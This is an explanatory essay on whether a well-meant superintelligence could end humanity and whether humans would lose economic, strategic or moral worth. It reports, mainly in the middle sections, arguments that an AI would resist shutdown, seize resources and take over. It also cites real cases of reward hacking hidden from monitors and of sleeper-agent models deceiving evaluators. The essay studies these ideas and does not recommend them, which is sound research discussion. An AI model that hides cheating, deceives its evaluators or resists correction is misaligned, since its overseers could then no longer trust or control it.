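# Could a friendly superintelligence still end humanity, and would humans become worthless?

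## What "friendly", "worthless" and "existential risk" mean

People often conflate two claims about superintelligent AI. One is that it could end humanity even if it were friendly. The other is that humans would become worthless once machines could do everything better. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, have argued mostly about survival, while economists and philosophers have said more about worth. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "friendly" in at least four senses and "worthless" in at least three. A claim that is plausible in one sense can be false, or even contradictory, in another.

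### How near superintelligence is

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, uses a slightly wider definition that also includes economic and military capacities. Under either definition, a superintelligence would be much more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or field mice.

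No such system exists in late 2026, but AI has moved quickly towards one. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Patel (2026) notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He also notes that the evaluator METR found the AI company Anthropic progressing about twice as fast on well-scoped tasks as a year earlier, probably in large part because AI now does much of the research. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) concedes that current models still lack basic learning abilities, which holds them back at ordinary work.

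Forecasts differ widely. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives around a 20% chance that an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving AI) will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, puts that chance above 50% in a conversation published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The futurist Naam (2026) sets out a sceptic's view of the idea in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*. Rendall and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047.

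### Four senses of "friendly"

"Friendly" sometimes means that a system's makers have good intentions. A superintelligence that is friendly in this sense could still cause disaster. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like present methods, and its argument depends only on the system ending up with the wrong goals, not on its makers being malicious. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a badly specified objective, or one that generalises unexpectedly, can produce dangerous behaviour even in a system with no consciousness or hostility.

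A second meaning is obedience, which researchers call intent alignment. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, defined it in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI "is trying to do what you want it to do". This definition concerns motive, not competence, so a human assistant who tries hard but misreads the diary is still aligned with the employer. It also leaves open whose wishes the system serves and whether those wishes are good, so a superintelligence that obeys a tyrant would still meet it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee even intent alignment. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

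It also matters why a system obeys. An AI might do what its operator wants because it has the same goals, or because it gets something in return, in which case it may obey only as long as it keeps benefiting. Value alignment is a related but stronger property, which means that the AI's own goals match what humans would want on reflection. A system that faithfully pursued someone's long-term values might still disobey that person, and even take control away from them for a while, because it judged that it could serve those values faster or more safely alone. Much confusion in the literature arises because writers use "alignment", without an adjective, for one of these properties while their readers have the other in mind.

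Benevolence towards all sentient beings is different again. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that the question about AI is less whether it is friendly to us than whether it favours promoting the wellbeing of every sentient being it encounters, "itself included". Such a system would care about humans but give them no special priority, so it could override human interests whenever doing so would create enough wellbeing for others.

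Finally, a system may be committed to human survival and flourishing in particular. This is probably what most people mean by "friendly", and under this definition the first claim, that a friendly superintelligence could still end humanity, contradicts itself. A system that has human survival among its highest aims, and is better than any human at working out how to achieve them, will not choose to end humanity. It might conceivably do so by mistake, but a mistake that kills everyone fits badly with the word "superintelligence". A hostile rival might also defeat it and end humanity, but then the rival would have done the killing.

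The claim therefore has content only when "friendly" means well-meant, obedient or benevolent, and its truth depends on something different in each case. For a well-meant system, it depends on whether the makers' intentions carry over into the machine. For an obedient one, it depends on whether doing what people ask would leave people in charge of the future. For a benevolent one, it depends on whether the best world for all sentient beings has humans in it. The common reply that a truly friendly AI would never harm us is correct about the committed kind, but it does not address the other three.

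### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

"Ending humanity" is also ambiguous. Human extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is alive. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that this is a demanding condition. A disaster that killed billions would not meet it if anyone survived, and people live in many places and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees. Anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why the last scattered groups would die, as well as why civilization would fall.

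Permanent disempowerment is a state in which humans survive, and might even be numerous and rich, but have lost meaningful influence over their future and have no realistic way to regain it. Delegating decisions to experts and institutions does not qualify on its own, because people keep the power to change the arrangement. Permanence is harder to establish than the loss of influence. Sienicki and Sienicki make a parallel point about a collapsed civilization, whose failure to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

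Researchers put a world of comfortable but powerless people in the same category as a world with no people because of how philosophers define existential risk. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, counts a risk as existential if it could bring an early end to the intelligent life that began on Earth, or could permanently ruin most of that life's "potential for desirable future development". On this view, such catastrophes differ from others because of the future they destroy. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the bigger difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because survivors could rebuild. Bostrom calculates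 that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10<sup>16</sup> more human lives of roughly a century each.

Disempowerment might leave all those lives in place, but it would take away any say in how they go. Whether that amounts to losing most of humanity's potential is partly a question of values, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. In the AXRP interview, Christiano put the loss from a complete failure of alignment at nearly 100%, though he said the result would probably not be quite as bad as a barren Earth. Someone who thinks a long, pleasant and well-cared-for life is most of what matters could reasonably put the loss much lower.

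Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, not *Homo sapiens*, so the death of every human does not necessarily count as an existential catastrophe if a worthy successor (a non-human mind or civilization that takes humanity's place) carries on. Sienicki and Sienicki classify human extinction as existential, as is more usual, but acknowledge that this assumes the relevant prospects would die with the species. In the plainer usage, an existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and the death of every human counts whatever follows.

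Published probabilities of AI catastrophe differ partly in whether they cover extinction, disempowerment or both. MIRI quotes two estimates by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI: a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" in the next 20 years, and a risk of more than 50% "of the existential threat". These need not conflict, since the second is broader than extinction and has no date. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover in the coming year at about 10%. A takeover could end in either extinction or disempowerment.

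Sienicki and Sienicki offer a simple piece of bookkeeping that helps here. Let *C* be a civilization-scale catastrophe and *E* any existential outcome. The total risk is then

P(*E*) = P(*C*) × P(*E* given *C*) + P(*E* without *C*).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% and the chance of then avoiding every existential outcome is 70%. The catastrophe route adds 3 percentage points to the total risk. The last term covers existential outcomes that occur without any dramatic event, such as gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them step by step. Anyone who estimates the risk by imagining only disasters has in effect set that term to zero.

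A system with only a little concern for people might well let them survive but still disempower them. The essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares such an AI to humans who discover a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most of us would not want it to die out if saving it were safe and took almost no effort, but that doesn't mean we would let the octopuses run things. Even an AI that is "friendly" in the committed sense, and so committed to keeping humans alive and comfortable, rules out disempowerment as well as extinction only if flourishing includes governing oneself. The research organisation RAND covers both when it sets "humanity's survival with agency" as a goal of American strategy, in a paper that Clark (2026) summarises in *Import AI 473*.

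### Three kinds of worth

The word "worthless" is also ambiguous, because a person can have economic, strategic or moral worth. Economic worth is what others will pay for a person's work. A retired schoolteacher has little of it, because nobody pays her to work any more. Strategic worth is the leverage a person has because rulers, firms or rivals need something from them, such as work, taxes, military service or consent. The schoolteacher has some, because politicians want her vote. Moral worth is how much a person's life and interests count, regardless of their usefulness. She has full moral worth, so killing her would be as wrong as killing a surgeon in mid-career.

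Getting from a conclusion about one kind of worth to a conclusion about another requires a further premise. Suppose machines come to do all work better and more cheaply, and human wages collapse as a result (economists dispute even this step). It would follow that people had lost their leverage only if leverage came from work alone, and the teacher's vote is a reason to doubt that. Concluding that people would then fare badly requires another premise, that the powerful look after only those they need. The LessWrong post *moral extension risk* contains something close to this premise. It argues that if good incentives, rather than anyone's high regard for humans, keep people flourishing, it is "crucial that humans and human institutions remain useful". It also observes that human civilizations have not historically shown much kindness to less developed ones, which is evidence about how the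 powerful tend to behave but does not show that the weaker peoples mattered less.

To conclude that useless people are morally worthless, we need the much more contentious premise that a life counts in proportion to its usefulness or intelligence. Few people would accept this about the teacher. But moral worth doesn't guarantee safety either, which the more hopeful writers can overlook. It protects people only where someone with power respects it. Enslaved people had full moral worth, and it did not protect them because those with power over them did not act on it.

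### Who holds which view

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI are the best-known defenders of the view that a well-meant superintelligence, built with anything like today's methods, would kill everyone. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they are open to caring about strange and alien minds, but argue that a rush to superintelligence would ruin that hope as well. Kokotajlo expects humans to lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. Erdil disagrees, and Patel says the two differ not only on timing but also on how well AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans would treat them, and on how much weight to give the fact that current AIs are mostly nice.

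Singer is among those who judge a superintelligence by its benevolence to all, and he accepts that the replacement of our species by other conscious, intelligent life would not in itself be a catastrophe. Researchers who worry about gradual disempowerment think that even obedient systems could displace humans. Some economists argue that human labour would stay in demand because of comparative advantage, the principle that it pays to trade even with someone who is worse at everything. Others reply that the resulting wage might be too low to live on. People who expect wages to collapse disagree about whether property, votes and law would still protect people with nothing left to sell.

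## How a system built with good intentions could end in extinction

Developers cannot put an intention directly into a machine, so they turn it into a training signal, a score that a computer can calculate, and adjust the system until it scores well. A company that wants an AI to make its customers happy might train it on customer ratings. Happier customers usually leave higher ratings, but a system that is good enough at raising ratings may find ways to do so that don't benefit customers. People can then be harmed as a side effect, even if neither the developers nor the system intended to hurt them.

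### Perverse instantiation

The best-known name for this kind of failure is "perverse instantiation", from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won't Kill Us* explains it as an AI satisfying its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the programmers who defined it. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose goal is to make people smile. Its programmers probably imagine it telling jokes, but it could paralyse everyone's facial muscles into a permanent grin. An article from the IEET, a think tank that studies emerging technology, suggests that people overlook the paralysis method because of natural biases and filters that a superintelligent AI may lack.

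*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, accepts that a superintelligence would understand what its programmers meant. A system whose goal was to make people smile would know that nobody wanted paralysed faces, but its goal would still be smiles. Some philosophers object that a system better than humans at everything must also be better at ethics, and so would see that such a goal was not worth pursuing if it harmed people. The usual answer is that moral reasoning is a skill, and a system could have it without acting on its conclusions, much as a historian can explain a religion's commandments without following them. That may be right, but nobody has been able to test it on a superintelligence.

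A toy example shows why the problem gets worse as systems get stronger. Suppose the company's AI has two possible policies, and each gets two scores from 0 to 10, one for ratings and one for how much customers really benefit.

| Policy | Score on the signal (ratings) | Score on the true aim (benefit to customers) |
|---|---|---|
| A: solve customers' problems | 8 | 8 |
| B: forge the ratings | 10 | 0 |

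A weak system cannot break into the ratings database, so policy A is the best it can do, and its developers see a helpful assistant. A stronger system can carry out either policy, and it picks policy B because B scores 10 and A scores 8. The score has risen by two points, while the benefit to customers has fallen from 8 to 0. The two systems have the same goal and differ only in ability. The stronger system can still do everything the weak one could, so extra ability can never lower the best available score, but it can lower the true value of the policy that gets that score.

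The company could fix this particular problem by auditing the ratings, which might cut B's score to 5. But its engineers would have to think of B first, and a more capable system might find a third policy that passes the audit, scores 9 and is just as useless. Finding solutions nobody has thought of is a large part of what people want from AI, so developers cannot simply train that ability away.

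### MIRI's route from wrong goals to extinction

The toy example ends in forged ratings, which are far less serious than extinction. MIRI tries to explain how a system could go that far. Its essay uses the chess program Stockfish to illustrate goal-directed behaviour, since Stockfish keeps trying to win even when it has to change plans. MIRI expects any AI that can finish long, difficult tasks to be similarly persistent, because finishing them requires persistence. An engineer who wants to switch off such a system or give it a new goal is an obstacle to its current goal. Even without an instinct for self-preservation, the system has a reason to keep running, because doing so makes it more likely to reach almost any goal.

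Most goals are easier to reach with more resources, including the air, water, food and sunlight that people need to live. MIRI adds that humans could threaten the system by building a rival superintelligence, which gives it a reason to remove them. Even a system too powerful for rivals to threaten might expand its machinery so fast that waste and heat made the Earth uninhabitable within months. Modest goals may not prevent this. In an example from *Superintelligence 12*, an AI that wants only ten paperclips may keep gathering resources after making them, because it can always become a little more certain that there are ten.

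MIRI considers the toy example too optimistic about current methods, because it assumes that the system ends up pursuing the signal. Researchers call the problem of choosing the right goal "outer alignment", and the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system "inner alignment". Natural selection illustrates the inner problem. It shaped humans for a single result, passing on their genes, but they ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. It argues that developers are nowhere near able to build a superintelligence that grants their wish too literally, because they do not yet know how to make one want any particular thing.

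Engineers normally deal with such problems by trial and error. MIRI thinks this would fail here because a system with no chance of taking over is in a very different situation from one that has a chance. You learn very little about whether people would abuse real power by watching them play a board game when they know you are watching. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not step in aggressively and soon.

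That figure depends partly on how abruptly AI becomes superhuman. A reader of MIRI's essay objected that it implicitly assumes a very fast jump in ability, and so leaves out steps that the argument needs. If AI instead spent years near human level, developers could observe serious but survivable failures in real systems and use those systems to work on alignment. MIRI thinks using unaligned AIs for this is unsound. But the argument would then depend on how well people used the extra time, and it is hard to see how anyone could be 90% sure about that.

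### Would an indifferent AI leave us alone?

Suppose training goes wrong and produces a superintelligence that is indifferent to people. Soares argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that it would not leave us alone. Plants, animals and people all contain energy, and the system could collect it as well as the far larger supply in space. Doing so would be worthwhile if the living world held more energy than the collection used. Even if the system did not collect that energy, everyone would freeze if it enclosed the Sun to capture its output. Humans would also have just shown that they could build a superintelligence, and Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than guarding forever against their building another.

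In reply to the post, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, and that keeping the Earth habitable would slow it down by about a month. Even a very slight preference for human survival would then be enough for the AI to spare people. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would happily spend far more than that on strangers, wildlife or even the good treatment of fictional characters. He still thought there was about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions, mainly because AIs at war with each other could not risk even a short delay. An AI too weak to win safely might also kill people to win at all.

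Soares partly conceded this, saying that his post was only about a system with no concern for humans and that he had not thought much about very small amounts of concern. But he believes that getting a superintelligence to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. A system that cared slightly about something like humans might also prefer an improved copy to the originals, just as people who preserved a wilderness might redesign it to end the suffering of the animals there.

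Another participant in the same discussion estimated a 50% chance that a misaligned takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. Together, these imply a one-in-three chance that such a takeover would cause extinction, though the same person later judged both outcomes notably less likely. Soares's argument is strong if the system has no concern for humans. It is much less clear that a system trained on human writing and feedback would have none, and if it has even a little, Christiano's arithmetic starts to matter.

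### Are small errors in values fatal?

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, disputes an earlier step in the argument. She observes that people's values differ, and would probably still differ after long reflection, so "human values" are a range. A future run by an AI with values in that range would be no worse, on average, than one run by some other human. Developers therefore don't need perfect alignment, and nobody has shown how close is close enough.

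She also thinks AI may get closer to human values than people expect. Yudkowsky argued that human value is fragile, because leaving out one component, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats a single perfect moment forever. Grace replies that you could call human faces fragile for the same reason, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But AI systems that learn from photographs rarely leave out the nose. Children make that mistake when they draw from memory, and people make a similar one when they try to write down human values from memory and forget boredom.

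Grace's argument and the toy example can both be right, depending on how large the signal's errors get. Suppose the signal is never wrong by more than one point, whatever the system does. The best policy, with a true value of 8, then scores at least 7. The system will pick a policy that scores at least as high, so its choice has a true value of at least 6. More generally, if the error never exceeds *e*, choosing the highest score loses at most 2*e* of true value, however powerful the system is. Policy B does so much damage because the signal is wrong about it by ten points. The disagreement is about whether errors stay small everywhere, including in situations that never came up in training.

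Faces are weak evidence on that point. A face generator produces typical faces, close to the photographs it learned from. A program that searched every possible image for the one a face detector rated highest might well find a pattern that no person would recognise as a face. An AI that imitates decent people is more like the generator, while an AI that searches for the highest-scoring plan is more like the search program. Grace also allows that training might accidentally create a system that pretends to have the right values in order to win its freedom, in which case its real values could be almost anything.

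Some of Grace's other objections concern how a system pursues its goals. An AI might behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable without looking for strange new ways to do it. It might also care only about the near future, like a player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game and so has no reason to spend it amassing resources. Economic pressure could favour such systems, because employers often prefer staff who follow rules to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. In one of her scenarios, customers mostly want systems that turn inputs into outputs without trying to bring anything about. That pressure is real, but some pressure pushes the other way, and MIRI notes that the leading companies are explicitly trying to build AI that pursues goals.

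Grace also doubts that intelligence alone would let an AI defeat everyone else. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. This is a good reason not to expect one slightly superhuman system to conquer the world. It is less reassuring about the kind of system MIRI has in mind, which would be at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists thinking ten thousand times faster than humans. Such a nation would do about two centuries of thinking every week, although experiments and construction would slow its progress.

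### Evidence from existing systems

In October 2026, Google reported a small real example of well-meant training going wrong. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During the run, words related to reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) became 61% less frequent, but features of the model's solutions associated with it became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from about 11.2% to about 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused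 the omissions.

This is much like the toy example. Google wanted less cheating, but the training signal partly measured talk about cheating, and training exploited the difference. The result also fits MIRI's warning that penalising dangerous thoughts can drive them "underground", where developers are less likely to notice them. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. However, the run was small and not part of any production model.

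Older tests show that models can also deceive the people evaluating them. MIRI cites Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" paper of January 2024, in which researchers gave an AI secret instructions during training. The AI hid the instructions when tested. It also tried, incompetently, to work out when to lie to its evaluators so that they would release it and it could carry out the instructions. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, reported similar findings about OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. Anthropic's result shows that good behaviour in a test can hide a different aim, though it is not a case of good intentions going wrong, because the researchers planted the instructions on purpose. MIRI expects models to get better at deception as they become more capable.

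Sienicki and Sienicki stress that evidence for one step on a path to catastrophe does not automatically support the whole path. Google's training run supports the early steps, in which the training signal differs from the developers' aims and the system learns to exploit the difference. The deception tests support MIRI's doubts about judging a system by its behaviour. None of this shows a system that gathers resources or could defeat its makers. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google built to tempt it to do so, though Dragan and Popa report that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. An optimist can reasonably take comfort that researchers noticed these problems. MIRI would reply that a superintelligence would know to behave well until it no longer had to, so clean test results would be the weakest evidence for the system whose safety matters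 most.

### Accidents by a well-aligned system

Even if developers solved all of these problems and built an AI that really wanted humans to flourish, it might conceivably wipe us out by accident. People who ski raise their chance of dying, although they have no wish to hit a tree, and many would say on reflection that the risk was worth it. A well-aligned superintelligence might likewise take risks for our benefit and with our approval, and one of those risks might eventually kill us all. This could happen because the first superintelligences might be only somewhat better than people, and might be better at carrying out plans than at judging where those plans would lead.

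The analogy shows that wanting people to live is compatible with putting them in danger, but it is a poor guide to how much danger such a system would accept. Skiers mostly risk their own lives, whereas a superintelligence would risk the lives of everyone alive and everyone who might come after them. On Bostrom's figure of at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, even a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of at least ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Small risks also accumulate. With an annual extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity would have only about a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years.

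A wise system committed to human survival would therefore decline most gambles of this kind. But it could not decline all of them, because doing nothing is risky too. If a new technology had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone but removed a 1% chance of a pandemic that would do the same, refusing it would be the greater risk.

How cautious a system is also depends on its attitude to risk, which intelligence alone does not determine. A system that maximises the expected number of happy lives would accept a bet with a 51% chance of doubling that number and a 49% chance of ending humanity, because accepting raises the expected number. It would accept again every time the bet was offered, and after ten rounds humanity would have about a 0.1% chance of having survived. Real choices are unlikely to be this simple. But if most people would be horrified by a system that took the bet, then its attitude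 to risk is itself a form of misalignment, and the resulting extinction would not be entirely accidental.

Obedience creates a more practical danger. If users asked an obedient system for dangerous biological or military technology, it might build it long before anyone had worked out a defence.

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) argues that even a well-aligned AI would create existential risks, because general intelligence brings a greater ability to change the world than to predict the consequences. Its evidence comes from evolution. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for more than 450 million years and survived several mass extinctions, while *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years and can already destroy itself. Studies of past mass extinctions do not list intelligence among the traits that helped species survive, and mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction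 today.

The evidence is weaker than it looks. It compares a figure for horseshoe crabs, a whole group of related genera, with a figure for humans, one young species. Large-brained mammals are vulnerable because they have long pregnancies and small litters, which doesn't apply to software. Humans are also the only species with general intelligence available to study, and they have not gone extinct. Klotz acknowledges that his argument is suggestive, not conclusive, and that comparing humans with surviving lineages leaves out the many simple ones that died out.

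He thinks the best objection is that intelligence can also prevent extinction, for instance by deflecting an asteroid, which horseshoe crabs cannot do. He answers that humans have so far created extinction risks faster than they have learned to manage them. This seems to be his most important point, but it depends on the order in which things happen, and a superintelligence might be able to change that order. It could work on the vaccine before the virus, or refuse to build a weapon until a defence existed. Humans often fail to do this because they expect their rivals to go ahead anyway, and a cautious superintelligence with reckless rivals could face the same pressure.

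## Why a benevolent superintelligence might prefer a world without humans

Some philosophers expect a superintelligence to be better at ethics than people, a view that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) links to the Kantian tradition. If they are right, the system might be kinder and fairer than any human, but this would protect people only if the best world by its moral standard included them. Such a system would not have a mistaken goal of the kind MIRI fears, and its makers might agree with every principle it started from.

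D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, distinguishes moral alignment from safety, which people often confuse. An AI is morally aligned if a plausible set of moral rules largely guides what it does, and it is safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger humans. An abusive chatbot that only a few thick-skinned researchers can reach is safe but not moral. An AI that sacrifices human test subjects because the benefits outweigh their deaths may be moral according to a respectable theory, but it is not safe.

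### An anti-natalist superintelligence

Anti-natalism is the view that coming into existence is bad, or at least that people should not have children. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, the philosopher Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that adopts this view because it cares about us. His argument has five premises.

1. The system is a moral authority. It reasons better than people about ethics, as about everything else, and people accept this. It is also altruistic and respects the values they gave it.
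2. Lives contain more suffering than the beings living them notice. Evolution built self-deception into every nervous system, and biological creatures almost never achieve even a neutral balance of good and bad experience.
3. Suffering has priority. It has an urgency that happiness lacks, and most people already think it matters more to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier. The system infers that reducing suffering is a deeper human value than increasing joy.
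4. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
5. Humans cannot accept all this because they have an "existence bias", an evolved drive to keep living at almost any cost.

The system concludes that non-existence would be best for all future self-conscious beings on Earth, and it decides to act on that conclusion.

Metzinger presents this as a tool for thinking, not a prediction, and gives it no probability. It shows only that one can describe such a system without contradiction. The machine tries to make people's existing intuitions consistent, and Metzinger does not assume that it discovers moral facts hidden from us. Anyone who dislikes the result therefore has to say which premise is wrong.

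Anti-natalists generally reject killing. They want people to stop having children so that humanity ends peacefully. The fourth premise supports only an end to births, because a living person who dies may lose decades that they wanted, while someone who never exists misses nothing. Ending births would still cause extinction. If nobody had a child after today, the last human would probably die within about 120 years.

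The peaceful version depends on people agreeing, but Metzinger expects that they would declare war on the AI at once. The AI could then give up, keep arguing or prevent births by force. If it believed billions of miserable lives were at stake, it would have a strong reason to use force. D'Alessandro mentions the gentler possibility of an anti-natalist AI bargaining with people, for instance by offering to help them live longer if they stop creating new lives.

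The second premise looks weakest. Metzinger accepts that it might be false, or that people might make it false with meditation, drugs or brain-altering technology. In his "Scenario 2", the superintelligence redesigns human minds so that people's lives go well, although wild animals would continue to suffer. The existence bias does little to support the premise. Evolution would have given us a strong desire to live whether our lives were good or bad, so the desire is poor evidence of either. A system that ignored people's own opinion of their lives would need another way to measure welfare, and the scenario does not include one.

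### What the makers mean by ethics

Lukas Gloor, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to reduce suffering, thinks existence bias is a useful concept and sees many reasons to put suffering first. But in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*, he objects that the scenario assumes what it sets out to show. There is probably no single correct way to teach a machine ethics, so the machine's conclusions depend on what its makers build in.

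The system's makers might want it to learn values from people's behaviour. People mostly choose to go on living, and a system that treated those choices as conclusive evidence of what people value could never conclude that people were biased. The makers might instead ask it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent. But people's wishes conflict, and some of the many ways to resolve the conflicts might lead to anti-natalism, while others would not. Gloor adds that counting only good and bad experiences leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

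An anti-natalist result is therefore possible only if the makers let the system reach conclusions that most people vehemently reject. They could forbid such conclusions in advance, but a similar veto in an earlier century might have protected slavery. Gloor favours a compromise between value systems that gives everyone something close to what they want. This would probably exclude universal anti-natalism but permit Scenario 2 if enough people liked the details.

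The reply shows that greater intelligence would not automatically lead to anti-natalism. It is less reassuring about developers who choose open-ended moral inquiry in good faith, because they may not be able to predict where their choices lead.

### Rules against harm can point the same way

D'Alessandro argues that deontology, a morality of duties and prohibitions, might not rule out extinction. Many deontologists think that the reasons against causing a harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. Every new person will feel some pain, so on this view creating one is permissible only if the good in that life vastly outweighs the bad. This version of the argument requires only that a typical life is not overwhelmingly good, a much milder claim than the anti-natalist philosopher David Benatar's view that most lives are very bad.

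Most deontologists would still forbid an AI to kill people in order to stop them having children, because they think each agent must avoid doing wrong itself, not minimise wrongdoing in general. D'Alessandro describes a possible exception. Suppose the AI expects its owners to use it to settle the galaxy or mass-produce digital minds, creating 10<sup>23</sup> new beings. It would see its part in this as an enormous wrong. Some philosophers hold that you should commit a smaller wrong now if that is the only way to keep yourself from committing greater ones later. An AI that agreed with them might disable all ten billion or so humans before they could use it. It might switch itself off instead, but developers would probably replace a system that did that.

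D'Alessandro shows that an AI could follow recognised rules against harm and still threaten everyone. The argument has many steps, however, and he does not claim that moral AI would usually be dangerous.

### Minds that outrank ours

A system that valued happiness as much as suffering might also come to prefer a world without humans. Suppose it learned morality from human writing, where people often justify putting humans above animals by saying that humans are more intelligent, understand more and have richer lives. By the same reasoning, a mind as far above us as we are above mice would matter more than we do. It is difficult to find a principle that ranks humans above animals without naming either and doesn't also allow something to rank above humans.

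Developers might miss the problem because ordinary tests do not cover cases where the system could create better minds, which are the only cases where it would disagree with them. If they asked it whether to rescue a child or a dog, or how much a hospital should spend on a treatment, it would answer much as they would. The system would not need to dislike people to end humanity, since their deaths could be a side effect of creating those minds.

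One defence is that all beings above a certain level count equally. A superior mind would then no longer count for more than a person, but the system might try to fill the world with as many beings as possible just above that level. Humans would probably be an inefficient way to do this, because they need food, houses and decades of upbringing.

A better reply is that ability may not be why people favour humans. Most people would save a newborn baby before a clever adult chimpanzee. A system that learned from such choices, as well as from the reasons people give, might acquire something closer to loyalty to humans. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would learn that loyalty or a preference for ability.

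### Super-beneficiaries and the replacement sum

A more intelligent mind could have a stronger claim on resources than a person without mattering more morally. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) defines a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting wellbeing from resources. It also defines a "super-patient" as a being with higher moral status than a human, but that idea is more controversial, and the paper's main argument does not need it. Super-beneficiaries resemble philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", which gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Nozick used it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total wellbeing.

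Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could become super-beneficiaries. Computers can copy software almost instantly, and fast hardware might fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year. Digital minds might also feel stronger pleasures. Evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of having more offspring, while no single meal matters that much. Designers could avoid this imbalance in digital minds. If wellbeing consists in getting what you want, they could also build a mind with a single, easily satisfied desire, such as that someone press a particular red button once. These routes apply under different theories of wellbeing, so rejecting one theory does not remove the problem.

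The resulting sums can be very lopsided. In one of their examples, the energy that keeps a human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Suppose, more extremely, that the resources for one human could run 1,000 digital minds, each with ten times a human's welfare. If the human's welfare is 1, the digital minds' total is

1,000 × 10 = 10,000.

A system that simply added up welfare would therefore favour replacement by 10,000 to 1.

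Doubts about machine consciousness would do little to change this. If the system saw only a 1% chance that digital minds felt anything, the expected ratio would still be 100 to 1. The chance would have to fall below one in 10,000 before the comparison favoured humans. Maximising average welfare would also favour removing the humans, because in a world that contained both groups, doing so would raise the average to 10. Once super-beneficiaries exist, Shulman and Bostrom write, simple utilitarianism implies that we should give them everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

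The figures in the calculation are invented, and one of its two factors is easier to dispute than the other. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that easy copying makes a population large but does not make any member of it a super-beneficiary. Someone who thinks that small claims do not simply add up, so that no number of headaches could outweigh a death, might therefore ignore the factor of 1,000 and consider only the factor of ten.

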